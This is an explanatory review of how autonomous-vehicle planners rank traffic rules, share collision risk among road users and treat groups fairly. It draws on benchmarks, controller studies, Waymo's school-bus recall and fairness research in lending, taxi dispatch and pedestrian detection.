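Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) describe a Waymo that left its lane to avoid a fallen scooter rider and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Their benchmark, *ScenicRules*, is meant to distinguish between such reasons for leaving a lane. It sorts 19 rules into groups such as safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to order 19 rules, so designers set priorities between groups instead of between individual rules. For an ambulance on duty, they could rank progress above road compliance.

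Chang and colleagues compared their default priorities with people's choices between pairs of trajectories in 92 driving scenarios. The default priorities matched these choices 80.9% of the time, about as often as two statistical models trained on such choices (79.1% and 82.3%). The typical person agreed with the group's overall preference only about 84% of the time, so no fixed ranking could have matched everyone.

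They then let an algorithm swap the priorities of groups separately for each scenario, keeping safety-critical rules at the top. Agreement rose to 85.1% when it could swap only neighbouring groups and 86.0% when it could swap any two. The algorithm seems to have chosen each scenario's priorities using the same judgements later used to measure agreement, so the gain may be smaller in new situations.

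In one scenario, several pedestrians came close to the car. The default ranking favoured changing lanes to leave them more room, but most people wanted the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues attribute this preference to the pedestrians having closed the gap themselves. This suggests that the public also cares about who causes a violation, although accepting a close pass is very different from accepting a harder collision.

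The wording of a rule can matter as much as its priority. The default rule about staying on the correct side of the road considers the whole car. Checking only the car's centre changed 69 of the rulebook's preferences and lowered agreement by about two percentage points. Changing how vehicles were classified as in front of or beside the car altered only 23 preferences, but in 251 cases a different rule decided the comparison. A rulebook's preferences can therefore match people's even when the reasons behind them differ.

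The benchmark also includes 200 common traffic scenarios and 27 based on collision reports. Chang and colleagues ran two simple driving programs through them in simulation, using a search that adjusted speeds and distances to provoke violations. Depending on the program and the type of scenario, between 77% and 99% of runs broke at least one rule. Because the search was designed to produce failures and even minor violations counted, these percentages are not failure rates for normal driving.

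### Strict priority and weighted sums

A planner can apply ranked rules in strict order of priority, or it can add up their violations with weights. A weighted sum allows a serious violation if the savings elsewhere are large enough, so the planner in the earlier cyclist example will pass closely whenever the time saved outweighs the penalty. Strict priority allows any amount of harm under a lower rule for the smallest improvement under a higher one. For example, if avoiding close passes has strict priority over time, the planner will drive an extra hour to avoid one.

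When each rule is either kept or broken, weights can reproduce strict priority. Chang and colleagues give each rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules below it. Four fully ranked rules have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the first is worse than breaking the other three, whose weights total 7. No choice of weights works when violations come in degrees, because a large enough violation of a low rule can outweigh a tiny violation of a high one.

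Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) keep the strict order in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*. Their controller first tries to satisfy every rule. If it cannot, it relaxes rules according to their priority and keeps the violations as small as possible, without exceeding physical limits such as the car's maximum braking. The method requires every pair of rules to be ranked or tied. It can also grade a finished drive. The drive fails if the controller finds a trajectory that violates the ranked rules less, so a drive that broke a rule can still pass if the controller finds nothing better.

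Solving a series of problems in priority order takes time, and a car may need a new plan ten times a second. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) use weights instead in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. Their controller sorts nine families of rules into four tiers and penalises the square of each tier's violation:

| Tier | Weight |
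|---|---|
| Safety | 100,000,000 |
| Regulation | 100,000 |
| Comfort | 100 |
| Efficiency | 1 |

They state that these weights favour the higher tiers without guaranteeing their priority. The penalty grows with the square of the violation, so small violations incur very small penalties. Crossing the road-edge margin by 1 centimetre incurs a penalty of 100,000,000 × 0.01² = 10,000. Exceeding the speed limit by about 0.32 metres per second incurs the same penalty, so the controller will cross the margin by a centimetre if the alternative is to exceed the limit by more than 0.32 metres per second.

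Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the controller in simulation on 150 recorded traffic scenarios, using a separate program that scored 25 rules. The median planning time was 28 milliseconds. Without a time limit, a few plans took up to 5.74 seconds. With a 90-millisecond limit on the solver, the longest took 104 milliseconds. About 12% of plans reached the limit, in which case the car used the best result found so far.

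The controller complied with the 16 safety and regulatory rules 93.6% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the recorded human drivers and about 92% for two simpler planners. It kept a better following distance than the humans, but its compliance was 2.3 points lower for the speed limit and 2.9 points lower for staying on drivable surfaces. The scores count a rule as followed when it does not apply, so they are more useful for comparing drivers than as safety rates. The controller scored about 10 points lower on two further rules, which measured how closely the car followed the human's path. Its designers see this as a difference in style.

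To test whether the tiers mattered, the researchers gave all four the same weight of 10,000. The average shortfall against the human drivers on the safety and regulatory rules grew from 0.04 to 0.91 points. Raising every weight to 100,000,000 widened it slightly, to 1.03 points, so the benefit came from the differences between the weights, not their size. The simulator gave the controller the exact position of everything, and 12 of the 25 rules had no term of their own in the controller's calculations.

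### Waymo's school-bus violations

Even with the right priorities, a planner can break a rule if it looks only a short way ahead. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) describe a car overtaking a long truck on a German motorway as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. A planner that looks two seconds ahead detects no violation until it is too late to finish overtaking or drop back. To prevent this, the researchers train a neural network to estimate violations beyond the planner's horizon and add the estimates to the cost of each trajectory.

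In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis broke a rule that was already in their software. US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, which the bus signals with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. The taxis stopped, but some drove on while the signals were still active.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains the cause. The software also had features to keep the taxis from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. After a release on 20 August changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, it sometimes classified a taxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the taxi forward to clear the path.

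In rulebook terms, two rules conflicted and the software ranked them in the wrong order. It had features for priority vehicles before August, but the problem appeared only when new predictions brought them into conflict with the duty to wait. A wrong order of priorities can therefore go unnoticed until someone changes a different part of the software. According to the recall report, the corrected software no longer ranks moving out of the way above staying stopped for the bus. With that order, the taxi should no longer move because of a mistaken prediction that it is blocking the bus.

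Waymo installed the correction between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and the company knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault. On 24 November, Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked Waymo in an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* about 19 incidents reported by the school district in Austin, Texas. The district had asked the company to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district said that five of the violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November reassuring it about software updates. Some of those taxis may not have had the correction yet, since installation continued until 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient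 and declined to suspend service.

Another violation followed on 12 January 2026, after the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

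Reordering the rules could not have prevented this, because the rule about school buses applies only if the software registers a school bus with active signals. As with the Cruise taxi, the planner had a false description of the scene, though this time a person had supplied the false information. The district reported another violation two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. In March 2026, the NTSB was still investigating the incidents.

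## Sharing risk fairly among road users

Two plans can follow every rule and still put different people in danger. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, gives the example of a self-driving car with a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving away from the truck makes the car's passengers safer, since they would fare worse in a collision with such a heavy vehicle, but it puts the cyclist in more danger. Moving away from the cyclist does the opposite. A crash is unlikely on any one trip, and a shift of half a metre would go unnoticed, but over millions of trips the choice affects who gets hurt.

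*Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger et al., 2021) argues that no position in the lane is neutral in how it shares risk among road users. Unlike the runaway trolley, which stays on its track if nobody acts, a car has no default path, and its planner computes every trajectory it might take. Manufacturers also have a reason to favour passengers. The paper cites research in which people agreed that cars should minimise overall risk but tended to prefer cars that put their own safety first.

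### Estimating the risk to each person

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that divides risk explicitly. It repeats four steps ten times a second:

1. Generate many possible trajectories for the next two seconds.
2. Estimate the risk that each trajectory poses to each road user, including the people in the car.
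3. Set aside the trajectories that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless all of them do.
4. Carry out the remaining trajectory with the lowest cost.

Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. To estimate the probability, a neural network predicts the most likely path of every other road user and how far they might stray from it. The planner then calculates how likely each of them is to be in the car's planned position at the same time.

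Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed. For road users A and B with masses m and speeds v, meeting at an angle α, the change for A is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to convert this change in speed into a probability of serious injury, with separate formulas for people inside and outside vehicles. Hits on the driver's side look worse in the records only because somebody is always in the driver's seat, so the researchers treated both sides alike. They left out age, gender and damage to property.

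The estimated risk changes along a trajectory. If it is 0.001, then 0.004, then 0.002, the planner records the highest value, 0.004, because adding the three could count the same collision more than once.

These risk estimates take most of the extra computing time. On one core of a laptop processor, the additions made the planning step about two and a half times as long, and weighing the ethical principles accounted for about 0.1% of the increase. The estimates are also incomplete, because they allow for uncertainty about where people will go but not about where they are now. If the sensors detect some pedestrians less reliably than others, the estimates will not reflect the difference.

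### A limit on acceptable risk

Like a speed limit, the maximum acceptable risk in step 3 rules out some trajectories however much time they would save. Geisslinger tested it on a simulated country road, where the car approached a slow scooter from behind while trucks were coming in the other lane. Without a limit, the car overtook because the penalty for driving slowly outweighed the added risk. With a limit of 10⁻⁷, it stayed behind the scooter, even without a programmed rule about overtaking. The planner has to look far enough ahead for this to work. With a horizon of one second instead of two, it could not assess the risk of overtaking properly.

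Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware rulebooks also use a threshold, but they count all trajectories within it as equally safe. The planner here still compares risks below its threshold, along with travel time and comfort. If every trajectory exceeds the threshold, it compares them on risk alone.

In simulation, a limit of 10⁻⁵ reduced total harm by about a fifth compared with having no limit, while a stricter limit of 10⁻⁶ reduced it by less. Geisslinger attributes the smaller reduction to the other vehicles following fixed paths, which meant the car could be hit if it slowed down or stopped. The limit hardly changed how the harm was divided between the car's occupants and everyone else, because that division depends on the cost function.

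### Dividing the risk

The risk part of the cost combines four terms, where Rᵢ is the risk to road user i and n is the number of risks being compared:

- Total risk, J_B, is the average of the risks.
- Equality, J_E, is the average difference between two risks, taken over all pairs.
- The worst-off term, J_M, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer in a collision, however improbable. The planner raises it to a power to bring it into a similar range to the other terms.
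- Responsibility, J_R, is the sum of rᵢRᵢ, where rᵢ says how far person i is responsible for the danger. It can be anything from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

Geisslinger's dissertation combines them as

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

where each w is a weight that somebody has to choose. The 2022 preprint prints the last term as w_B J_B, which would cancel the first. Its text shows that J_R was meant, but even with that correction, the dissertation's division by n is needed. Without it, in a scene with three people, the total-risk and responsibility terms together would reward the car for endangering anyone whose r was above 1/3.

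Suppose the car can choose between two trajectories. Trajectory 1 passes close to a cyclist, and trajectory 2 moves over towards the next lane. The risks in this example are far higher than real ones, to keep the numbers simple.

| | Trajectory 1 | Trajectory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the car's passenger | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Risk to a driver in the next lane | 0 | 0.01 |
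| Average risk | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| Average difference | 0.033 | 0.013 |

This comparison leaves out the worst-off and responsibility terms. A planner that minimises only total risk takes trajectory 1. If equality has the same weight as total risk, trajectory 1 has a cost of 0.053 and trajectory 2 has a cost of 0.037, so the planner takes trajectory 2. The planner switches to trajectory 2 when the weight of equality exceeds one sixth of the weight of total risk.

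In a real scene, the planner compares the risks to the car's occupants with those to other people one collision at a time, without first adding up the occupants' risks from different vehicles. It accounts for every possible collision involving its own car but doesn't calculate the risks that other vehicles pose to one another, so comparing totals would always overstate its occupants' danger relative to everyone else's.

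### Results from 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran all three through 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some were recordings of real traffic, and others were invented to be dangerous. As an illustration, the researchers gave every principle the same weight, without arguing that equal weights were right.

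Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison covered the 100 highest under each planner. The standard planner produced the highest risks for everyone. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less.

The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so another vehicle might slowly drive into the back of it, which a real driver would rarely do. The researchers left out the responsibility term because only the car could avoid a collision, so it made no sense to hold anyone else responsible.

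Geisslinger later repeated the test with weights from an online survey. Each participant answered nine questions about how to divide risk between two strangers, such as whether to expose one to a likely minor injury or the other to an unlikely severe one. The average weights were 0.53 for total risk, 0.35 for the worst-off and 0.12 for equality. The 247 people whose answers counted were mostly young men, many of them German. Their answers varied widely, and Geisslinger calls the average a compromise rather than a consensus.

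The harm from all the simulated collisions, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible harm to one road user, was as follows:

| Planner | Own car | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
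| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 1.91, but increased harm to its own occupants by 0.51 and to people in other vehicles by 1.07 (from 3.16 to 4.23). A planner that only minimised total risk protected pedestrians and cyclists almost as well as the combined planner, and protected everyone else slightly better. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from counting other people's risks at all, rather than from the choice of principles for dividing them.

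Even that conclusion is tentative, because the totals for the selfish and combined planners differ by 0.33, which is less than one collision at maximum harm, and a few collisions could account for most of the other differences. Geisslinger also found that in most scenarios the planned trajectories looked much the same whichever principle the planner followed, but in a few they were more than 10 metres apart after two seconds.

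### Risk from other people's point of view

The two parties to an encounter may face different risks and know different things about it. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. The car has tracked the other vehicle throughout, so it may correctly rate the manoeuvre as low-risk, but the other driver had no chance to see the car coming.

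Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues for ignoring such differences, both in what each side knows and in how badly a collision would hurt them. They are right that the planner ignores differences in knowledge, but its harm formula does account for differences in injury by including mass and whether a person is inside a vehicle.

For each encounter, their own planner estimates the risk as it appears from the car, given the car's uncertainty about the other road user, and the risk as it appears to the other road user, given that person's uncertainty about the car. An egoistic setting minimises the first risk, an altruistic setting minimises the second, and a collective setting minimises their average. All three also account for how well the car keeps to its route and speed.

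The researchers ran 683 simulated scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions, and varied how uncertain other people were about the car. The car took on 7.5 to 8.7% more risk under the collective setting than under the egoistic one, while the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8.4 to 22.3% on average. At one junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car let it pass first. The delay was small, and the average distance travelled in the T-junction scenarios fell by about 1%.

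The altruistic setting had the worst overall results because, compared with the collective setting, it put the car at much more risk without consistently making others much safer. Geisslinger had already rejected both altruism and egoism on principle. The dissertation follows the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed that fair rules are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society. Someone who doesn't know whether they will be the passenger or the cyclist cannot choose a rule to favour themselves or others.

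The percentages have limitations. Other vehicles again did not react to the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues set other people's uncertainty about the car by hand, because methods for estimating how predictable a car looks from outside are still at an early stage. They also measured success by the same kind of risk estimate the planner was minimising, rather than by injuries in simulated collisions.

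Tolksdorf and colleagues' definition of risk also affects how much room the car leaves other drivers. In a merging scenario, the car squeezed into a narrow gap when the other drivers were fairly certain what it would do, and waited for a wider one when they were not. Tolksdorf and colleagues consider this desirable, since a car should not surprise people. However, attentive drivers may get less room than inattentive ones as a result.

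### When the principles conflict

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues in Nature Machine Intelligence, which had also published the planner. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary of the debate, the objection is that the planner uses some ethical principles out of context and that the principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

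Geisslinger's dissertation agrees that they conflict. It includes cases in which each principle, used alone, makes a choice that many people would reject:

- Minimising total risk gives one person a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm, in preference to giving two people a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6 each.
- Equality prefers certain, maximum harm to both people over a 10% chance of very slight harm to one of them.
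- The worst-off principle prefers certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 to a 50% chance of maximum harm for each person, although the expected harm is higher.

Geisslinger treats these conflicts as a reason to combine the principles, as an expert group advising the European Commission had recommended. Geisslinger argues in the dissertation that philosophers look for complete and consistent theories, while engineers try to improve on what exists. A weighted sum always produces an answer, but its weights determine how much each principle counts against the others, and none of the principles specifies what those weights should be.

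The worst-off term shows that a principle can lose its justification when applied in a new setting. Rawls proposed giving priority to the worst-off when people choose the basic institutions of a society, partly because they would have no reliable probabilities to use. The planner has estimated the probabilities, but this term ignores them. In the simulations, the planner that used only this term did more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner did. *On Rawlsian Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Feldhaus, 2026) discusses the philosopher Derek Leben's earlier proposal to apply Rawls's theory to self-driving cars, along with criticisms of it.

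### Equality that benefits nobody

The equality term can also favor a trajectory that makes someone less safe and nobody safer. Suppose the car in the earlier example has a third trajectory, which gives all three people a risk of 0.03. Compared with trajectory 2, it triples the risk to the driver in the next lane and leaves the passenger and cyclist no safer. The average risk rises from 0.023 to 0.030, but the differences in risk disappear. With equal weights, the cost falls from 0.037 to 0.030, so the planner chooses trajectory 3.

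Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Whether it affects the planner depends on the weights. Raising the lowest of n risks by a small amount d adds d/n to the average risk and takes 2d/n off the average difference, so the combined cost of the two terms falls whenever equality has more than half the weight of total risk. The equal weights in the 2022 test were above that threshold, although the worst-off term or the cost of lost time could still have prevented the planner from raising the lowest risk. The survey weights, 0.12 for equality and 0.53 for total risk, are below it.

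The simulations suggest that levelling down may also be a practical problem. The people in the self-driving car usually faced the lowest risk, so they had the most to lose from equalising it. When the planner minimised inequality alone, harm to them was 5.42 higher than when it minimised total risk, while harm to everyone else was only 0.08 lower. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists fell by 0.69, but harm to people in other vehicles rose. Most of the added harm made nobody safer, though this was not pure levelling down, because pedestrians and cyclists benefited.

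A designer can avoid the problem and keep fairness as a goal. One way is to first discard any trajectory that is worse than another for somebody and better for nobody, in safety or travel time. Another is to replace the equality term with the sum of the squared risks, which gives more weight to people in greater danger and always increases when anyone's risk does. For trajectories 1, 2 and 3, the sums are 0.0026, 0.0019 and 0.0027. The planner would still choose trajectory 2 to spare the cyclist, but it would rank trajectory 3 last.

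### Less protection for people who cause danger

The responsibility term gives less weight to the safety of people who created the risk. Geisslinger and colleagues assign responsibility on three grounds. The first is breaking traffic rules. The planner works out the area each road user could legally reach, and if a collision would happen outside that area, it assigns responsibility to that road user. The second is the danger a vehicle poses because of its mass, so every motor vehicle gets a small amount of responsibility however well its driver behaves. The third is having had room to avoid the collision, as the rear driver usually has in a rear-end crash.

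Suppose the cyclist in the example has run a red light and the planner sets r at 0.5. The total-risk term then includes only half of the cyclist's risk. With the survey's weights for total risk and equality, the planner switches from trajectory 2 to trajectory 1. This raises the cyclist's risk from 0.03 to 0.05 and lowers the risk to the passenger and the other driver.

The best argument for this is that if somebody has to bear a risk, it is fairer for it to fall on the person who created it than on a bystander. Censi and colleagues' rulebook relies on a similar idea when it gives priority to avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault. Geisslinger and colleagues also hope to deter pedestrians who would step in front of a self-driving car because they know it will stop. This would not deter small children, and it probably would not deter other pedestrians if the planned trajectories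 usually look the same whichever principle the planner follows, since pedestrians would see little difference.

Planners also assign blame poorly. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a careless pedestrian differs morally from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker, and a planner cannot tell them apart. It may also blame a driver who swerved to avoid something the car's sensors could not detect. Even when the planner correctly identifies who broke a rule, exposing that person to a greater risk of serious injury may be far out of proportion to the offence. Geisslinger and colleagues leave open how much responsibility each offence should carry.

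The formula's safeguard, keeping r below 1, is also incomplete. It prevents the total-risk term from rewarding the car for endangering a responsible person, but the equality term can still do so. With the survey weights, this can happen once r exceeds about 0.55, if the responsible person is the one at lowest risk.

Assigning responsibility by mass is easier to defend than assigning it by conduct. The car can estimate mass, and using it shifts protection towards pedestrians and cyclists without judging anyone's behaviour. A designer could keep the mass-based part and otherwise count everyone's safety equally, regardless of who broke the rules.

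## Fair treatment of groups over many decisions

A planner can divide the risk of every manoeuvre fairly and still leave one neighbourhood, age group or race worse off over a year. Small disadvantages add up if they keep falling on the same people. A planner's decisions also change people's circumstances, which affects how it treats them later. The same decisions determine what data it can use for planning.

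Much of the research on this problem uses bank loans as an example. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, model lending as a Markov decision process. The bank keeps two numbers for each applicant, α and β, which work roughly like counts of past repayments and defaults, and it estimates the probability of repayment as α/(α + β). A repaid loan adds 1 to α and a default adds 1 to β. A refusal can add τ to β, because the applicant may turn to more expensive lenders and become less able to repay the next loan.

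Suppose two applicants both have an estimate of 75%, one from a long record (α = 12, β = 4) and one from a short record (α = 3, β = 1). The bank lends at 70% or above, but it has run out of money this month and refuses both. If τ is 1, the estimates fall to 12/17, or 71%, and 3/5, or 60%. Next month the bank lends to the first applicant and refuses the second, whose estimate drops to 50%. The bank applies the same rule to both people, but if minority applicants tend to have shorter records, as Wen and colleagues assume, the rule widens the gap between the groups.

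### Limiting the gap

Wen and colleagues keep the bank's reward separate from the applicants'. The bank's reward R is its expected profit minus a penalty for risk. The individual reward ρ is 1 when the bank offers a loan and 0 when it doesn't. The bank then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise R(π) subject to |ρ_maj(π) − ρ_min(π)| ≤ ε

where ρ_maj and ρ_min are the average individual rewards in the majority and minority groups over all future steps, with later steps counting for less. No amount of profit can make up for a gap larger than ε. This constraint expresses demographic parity, which requires the bank to offer both groups loans equally often. Another common requirement, equality of opportunity, compares only the people in each group who are qualified.

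When the list of states is finite and nobody changes group, a program can find the best policy exactly:

1. Let λ(s, a) stand for how often the policy takes action a in state s, again with later steps counting for less.
2. Require these frequencies to be consistent, so that people are in a state only as often as they start there or arrive from other states.
3. Require the average individual reward, calculated from λ, to be the same in both groups.
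4. Find the λ that gives the bank the most reward.
5. In each state, choose action a with probability λ(s, a) divided by the total for all actions in that state.

Every requirement is linear in λ, so standard linear programming solves the problem in polynomial time. The best fair policy may have to choose at random, and some problems have no fair policy. The loan problem always has a fair policy, because the bank could ignore the applications and hold a lottery.

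In the experiments, α and β could grow without limit, so Wen and colleagues used an approximate method that simulates many policies, keeps those with a small enough gap and concentrates the search around the most profitable of them. They set ε at 0.1 and based the starting population on American credit scores, with white applicants as the majority and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants as the minority.

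| Policy | Bank's reward | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint, race ignored | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Constraint that ignores the effects of decisions | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Constraint that includes those effects | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Same chance of a loan for everyone | 10.00 | 0 |

The policy with the largest gap never used race, so removing race from a planner's inputs does not make it fair. The full method reduced the gap by three quarters and the bank's reward by only 0.3%. Most of the reduction in the gap came from having any constraint at all. Including the effects of decisions reduced it by only another 0.04, and by only 0.01 under equality of opportunity. These differences depend partly on τ, which Wen and colleagues chose by hand because they had no data that followed borrowers over time. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) finds that fairness at each step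 may conflict with fairness in the long run, but that both are sometimes possible.

A bank also has trouble measuring the gap, because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose each group has 100 people who would repay, and the bank lends to 90 of them in one group and 50 in the other. Everyone the bank knows to be creditworthy got a loan, so the approval rate for creditworthy people appears to be 100% in both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that equality of opportunity always looks perfect when the bank measures it this way. Their algorithm predicts the missing outcomes, allows for errors in those predictions and encourages some exploratory lending to improve them. In tests on partly synthetic data, it did about as well as a program that knew every outcome.

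### Sending taxis to two districts

The same problem can arise in a fleet of self-driving taxis that always sends the nearest free car. No single dispatch favours anyone, but waiting times depend on where the planner parks the cars beforehand. Suppose the planner has 40 cars to divide between a city centre and an outlying district of the same size. The centre makes 90 of every 100 requests, each district uses only its own cars, and the average wait in minutes is 120 divided by the number of cars there. Putting 30 cars in the centre and 10 in the outlying district gives the lowest overall average wait, with waits of 4 minutes in the centre and 12 in the outlying district.

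A limit on the gap between the two waits changes the plan as follows:

| Largest gap allowed | Cars (centre, outlying) | Wait in centre | Wait in outlying district | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30, 10 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 4.80 |
| 6 minutes | 28, 12 | 4.3 | 10.0 | 4.86 |
| 2.5 minutes | 24, 16 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.25 |
| 0 | 20, 20 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.00 |

Moving the first two cars saves people in the outlying district 2 minutes and adds about 3 seconds to the overall average. Later moves add more, and closing the last 2.5 minutes of the gap adds 45 seconds to the average and makes everyone in the centre wait a minute longer. The example doesn't determine where to stop, but it shows that a planner with no limit saves very little time by leaving the outlying district so far behind.

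Without a limit, the gap can also grow. If the 12-minute wait puts some people off, requests in the outlying district might fall from 10 to 6 while the centre still makes 90. The planner would then get the lowest average wait by leaving only 8 cars in the outlying district, where the wait would rise to 15 minutes. The fleet's average, which is the company's main measure, would improve from 4.8 to about 4.5 minutes even though service got worse for the people who already waited longest. A gap limit of 2.5 minutes would prevent this by keeping 16 cars in the outlying district, however few people there request one.

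Real fleet planners mostly optimize for time and money, according to *Reproducibility in the Control of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (2025), a review that considers fairness underexplored. In *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated fleets using taxi records from Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco, and measured delays during trips rather than waits for a car. Even among trips of similar length, passengers from some districts had longer delays, and these differences grew as demand rose. When the fleet regularly rerouted a limited number of the most delayed cars around places where traffic had been waiting, both the overall delay and the differences between districts fell. Fairness therefore need not raise the average delay when the original plan is inefficient, unlike the plan in the two-district example. All the simulated trips started at once,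 which is a harsher test than normal traffic.

### From predictions to policies

Most fairness measures come from research on programs that make single predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. An auditor can run such a program on past cases and compare its error rates for different groups. This works less well for planners, as Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023) explain in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*. A policy's actions affect which states come up, so a fixed set of past cases can't show what would happen under a new policy. An auditor has to either simulate the policy, which may miss real problems, or deploy it, which may hurt people.

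Nashed and colleagues use the example of a power company that has to cut off some neighbourhoods when demand exceeds supply. Its planner may have an accurate probability of a shortage in each neighbourhood. But if the city has neglected the infrastructure in places where mostly people of one race live, the planner may keep cutting power there, even though its decisions are correct according to its model and the model doesn't include race. Because that information is missing, a designer often cannot simply add a constraint like that of Wen and colleagues, which requires data on who belongs to which group.

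A planner's model can also be too coarse. If it treats several neighbourhoods as one, the planner may cut off power to people who could have kept it. Adding detail takes more computation, since one more yes-or-no fact, such as whether a neighbourhood has backup generators, can double the number of states.

Group fairness also takes time to measure. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the example of a company that has seen three candidates from each of two groups and hired one from the first and two from the second. The hiring rates are one-third and two-thirds, but after only six decisions this difference is not evidence of bias. Checking a single plan provides even less evidence about group fairness.

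### Measuring several kinds of fairness

Group fairness compares averages across groups, while individual fairness requires similar people to get similar treatment. A company that hires everyone with ten years' experience treats similar applicants alike, but it will hire more men if more men have that much experience. A company that hires the best-qualified men and the same share of women, chosen at random, satisfies demographic parity, but it may reject a woman and hire a less qualified one.

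Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, measure both kinds of fairness together. They add two things to a Markov decision process: a record of past decisions, including the people and groups affected, and feedback on whether each decision was right, where this is available. Each fairness measure is a number that is 0 when treatment is equal and negative otherwise. For demographic parity, it is

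−|P(hired | group g) − P(hired | group h)|

over a window of recent decisions. The program learns a range of policies that trade these measures off against performance, and people choose among them.

The researchers tested this on two simulated tasks. In one, the program hired a team of 100 from applicants modelled on the Belgian population. In the other, it decided which card payments from customers on two continents to check for fraud. When the hiring program was optimised only for performance, it treated men and women almost equally but did less well on individual fairness. In the fraud task, where one continent had more fraud, policies with similar performance differed widely on some of the group measures.

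Two measures of individual fairness also conflicted. One compares the probabilities that a policy gives to similar people, and the other compares the decisions they actually get. Tossing a coin for every applicant would satisfy the first and fail the second, so the instruction "treat similar people alike" is imprecise. Longer windows generally improved group fairness, but a policy that is fair over 1,000 decisions can still be unfair over 100 of them.

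### Pedestrians that detectors miss

All these measures assume that the planner knows who is affected. In a car, that depends on the program that finds pedestrians in camera images. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that leading detectors did clearly worse on children. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, later tested eight detectors on street images in which people had labelled the pedestrians. These were the average shares of pedestrians that the detectors missed:

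| Group | Missed |
|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% |
| Children | 43.9% |
| Adults at night | 37.7% |
| Children at night | 63.2% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% |

Every detector missed children more often than adults, probably because children take up less of the image. The sample included only 591 children, but the gap appeared in all four datasets. The detectors missed women and men at about the same rate by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

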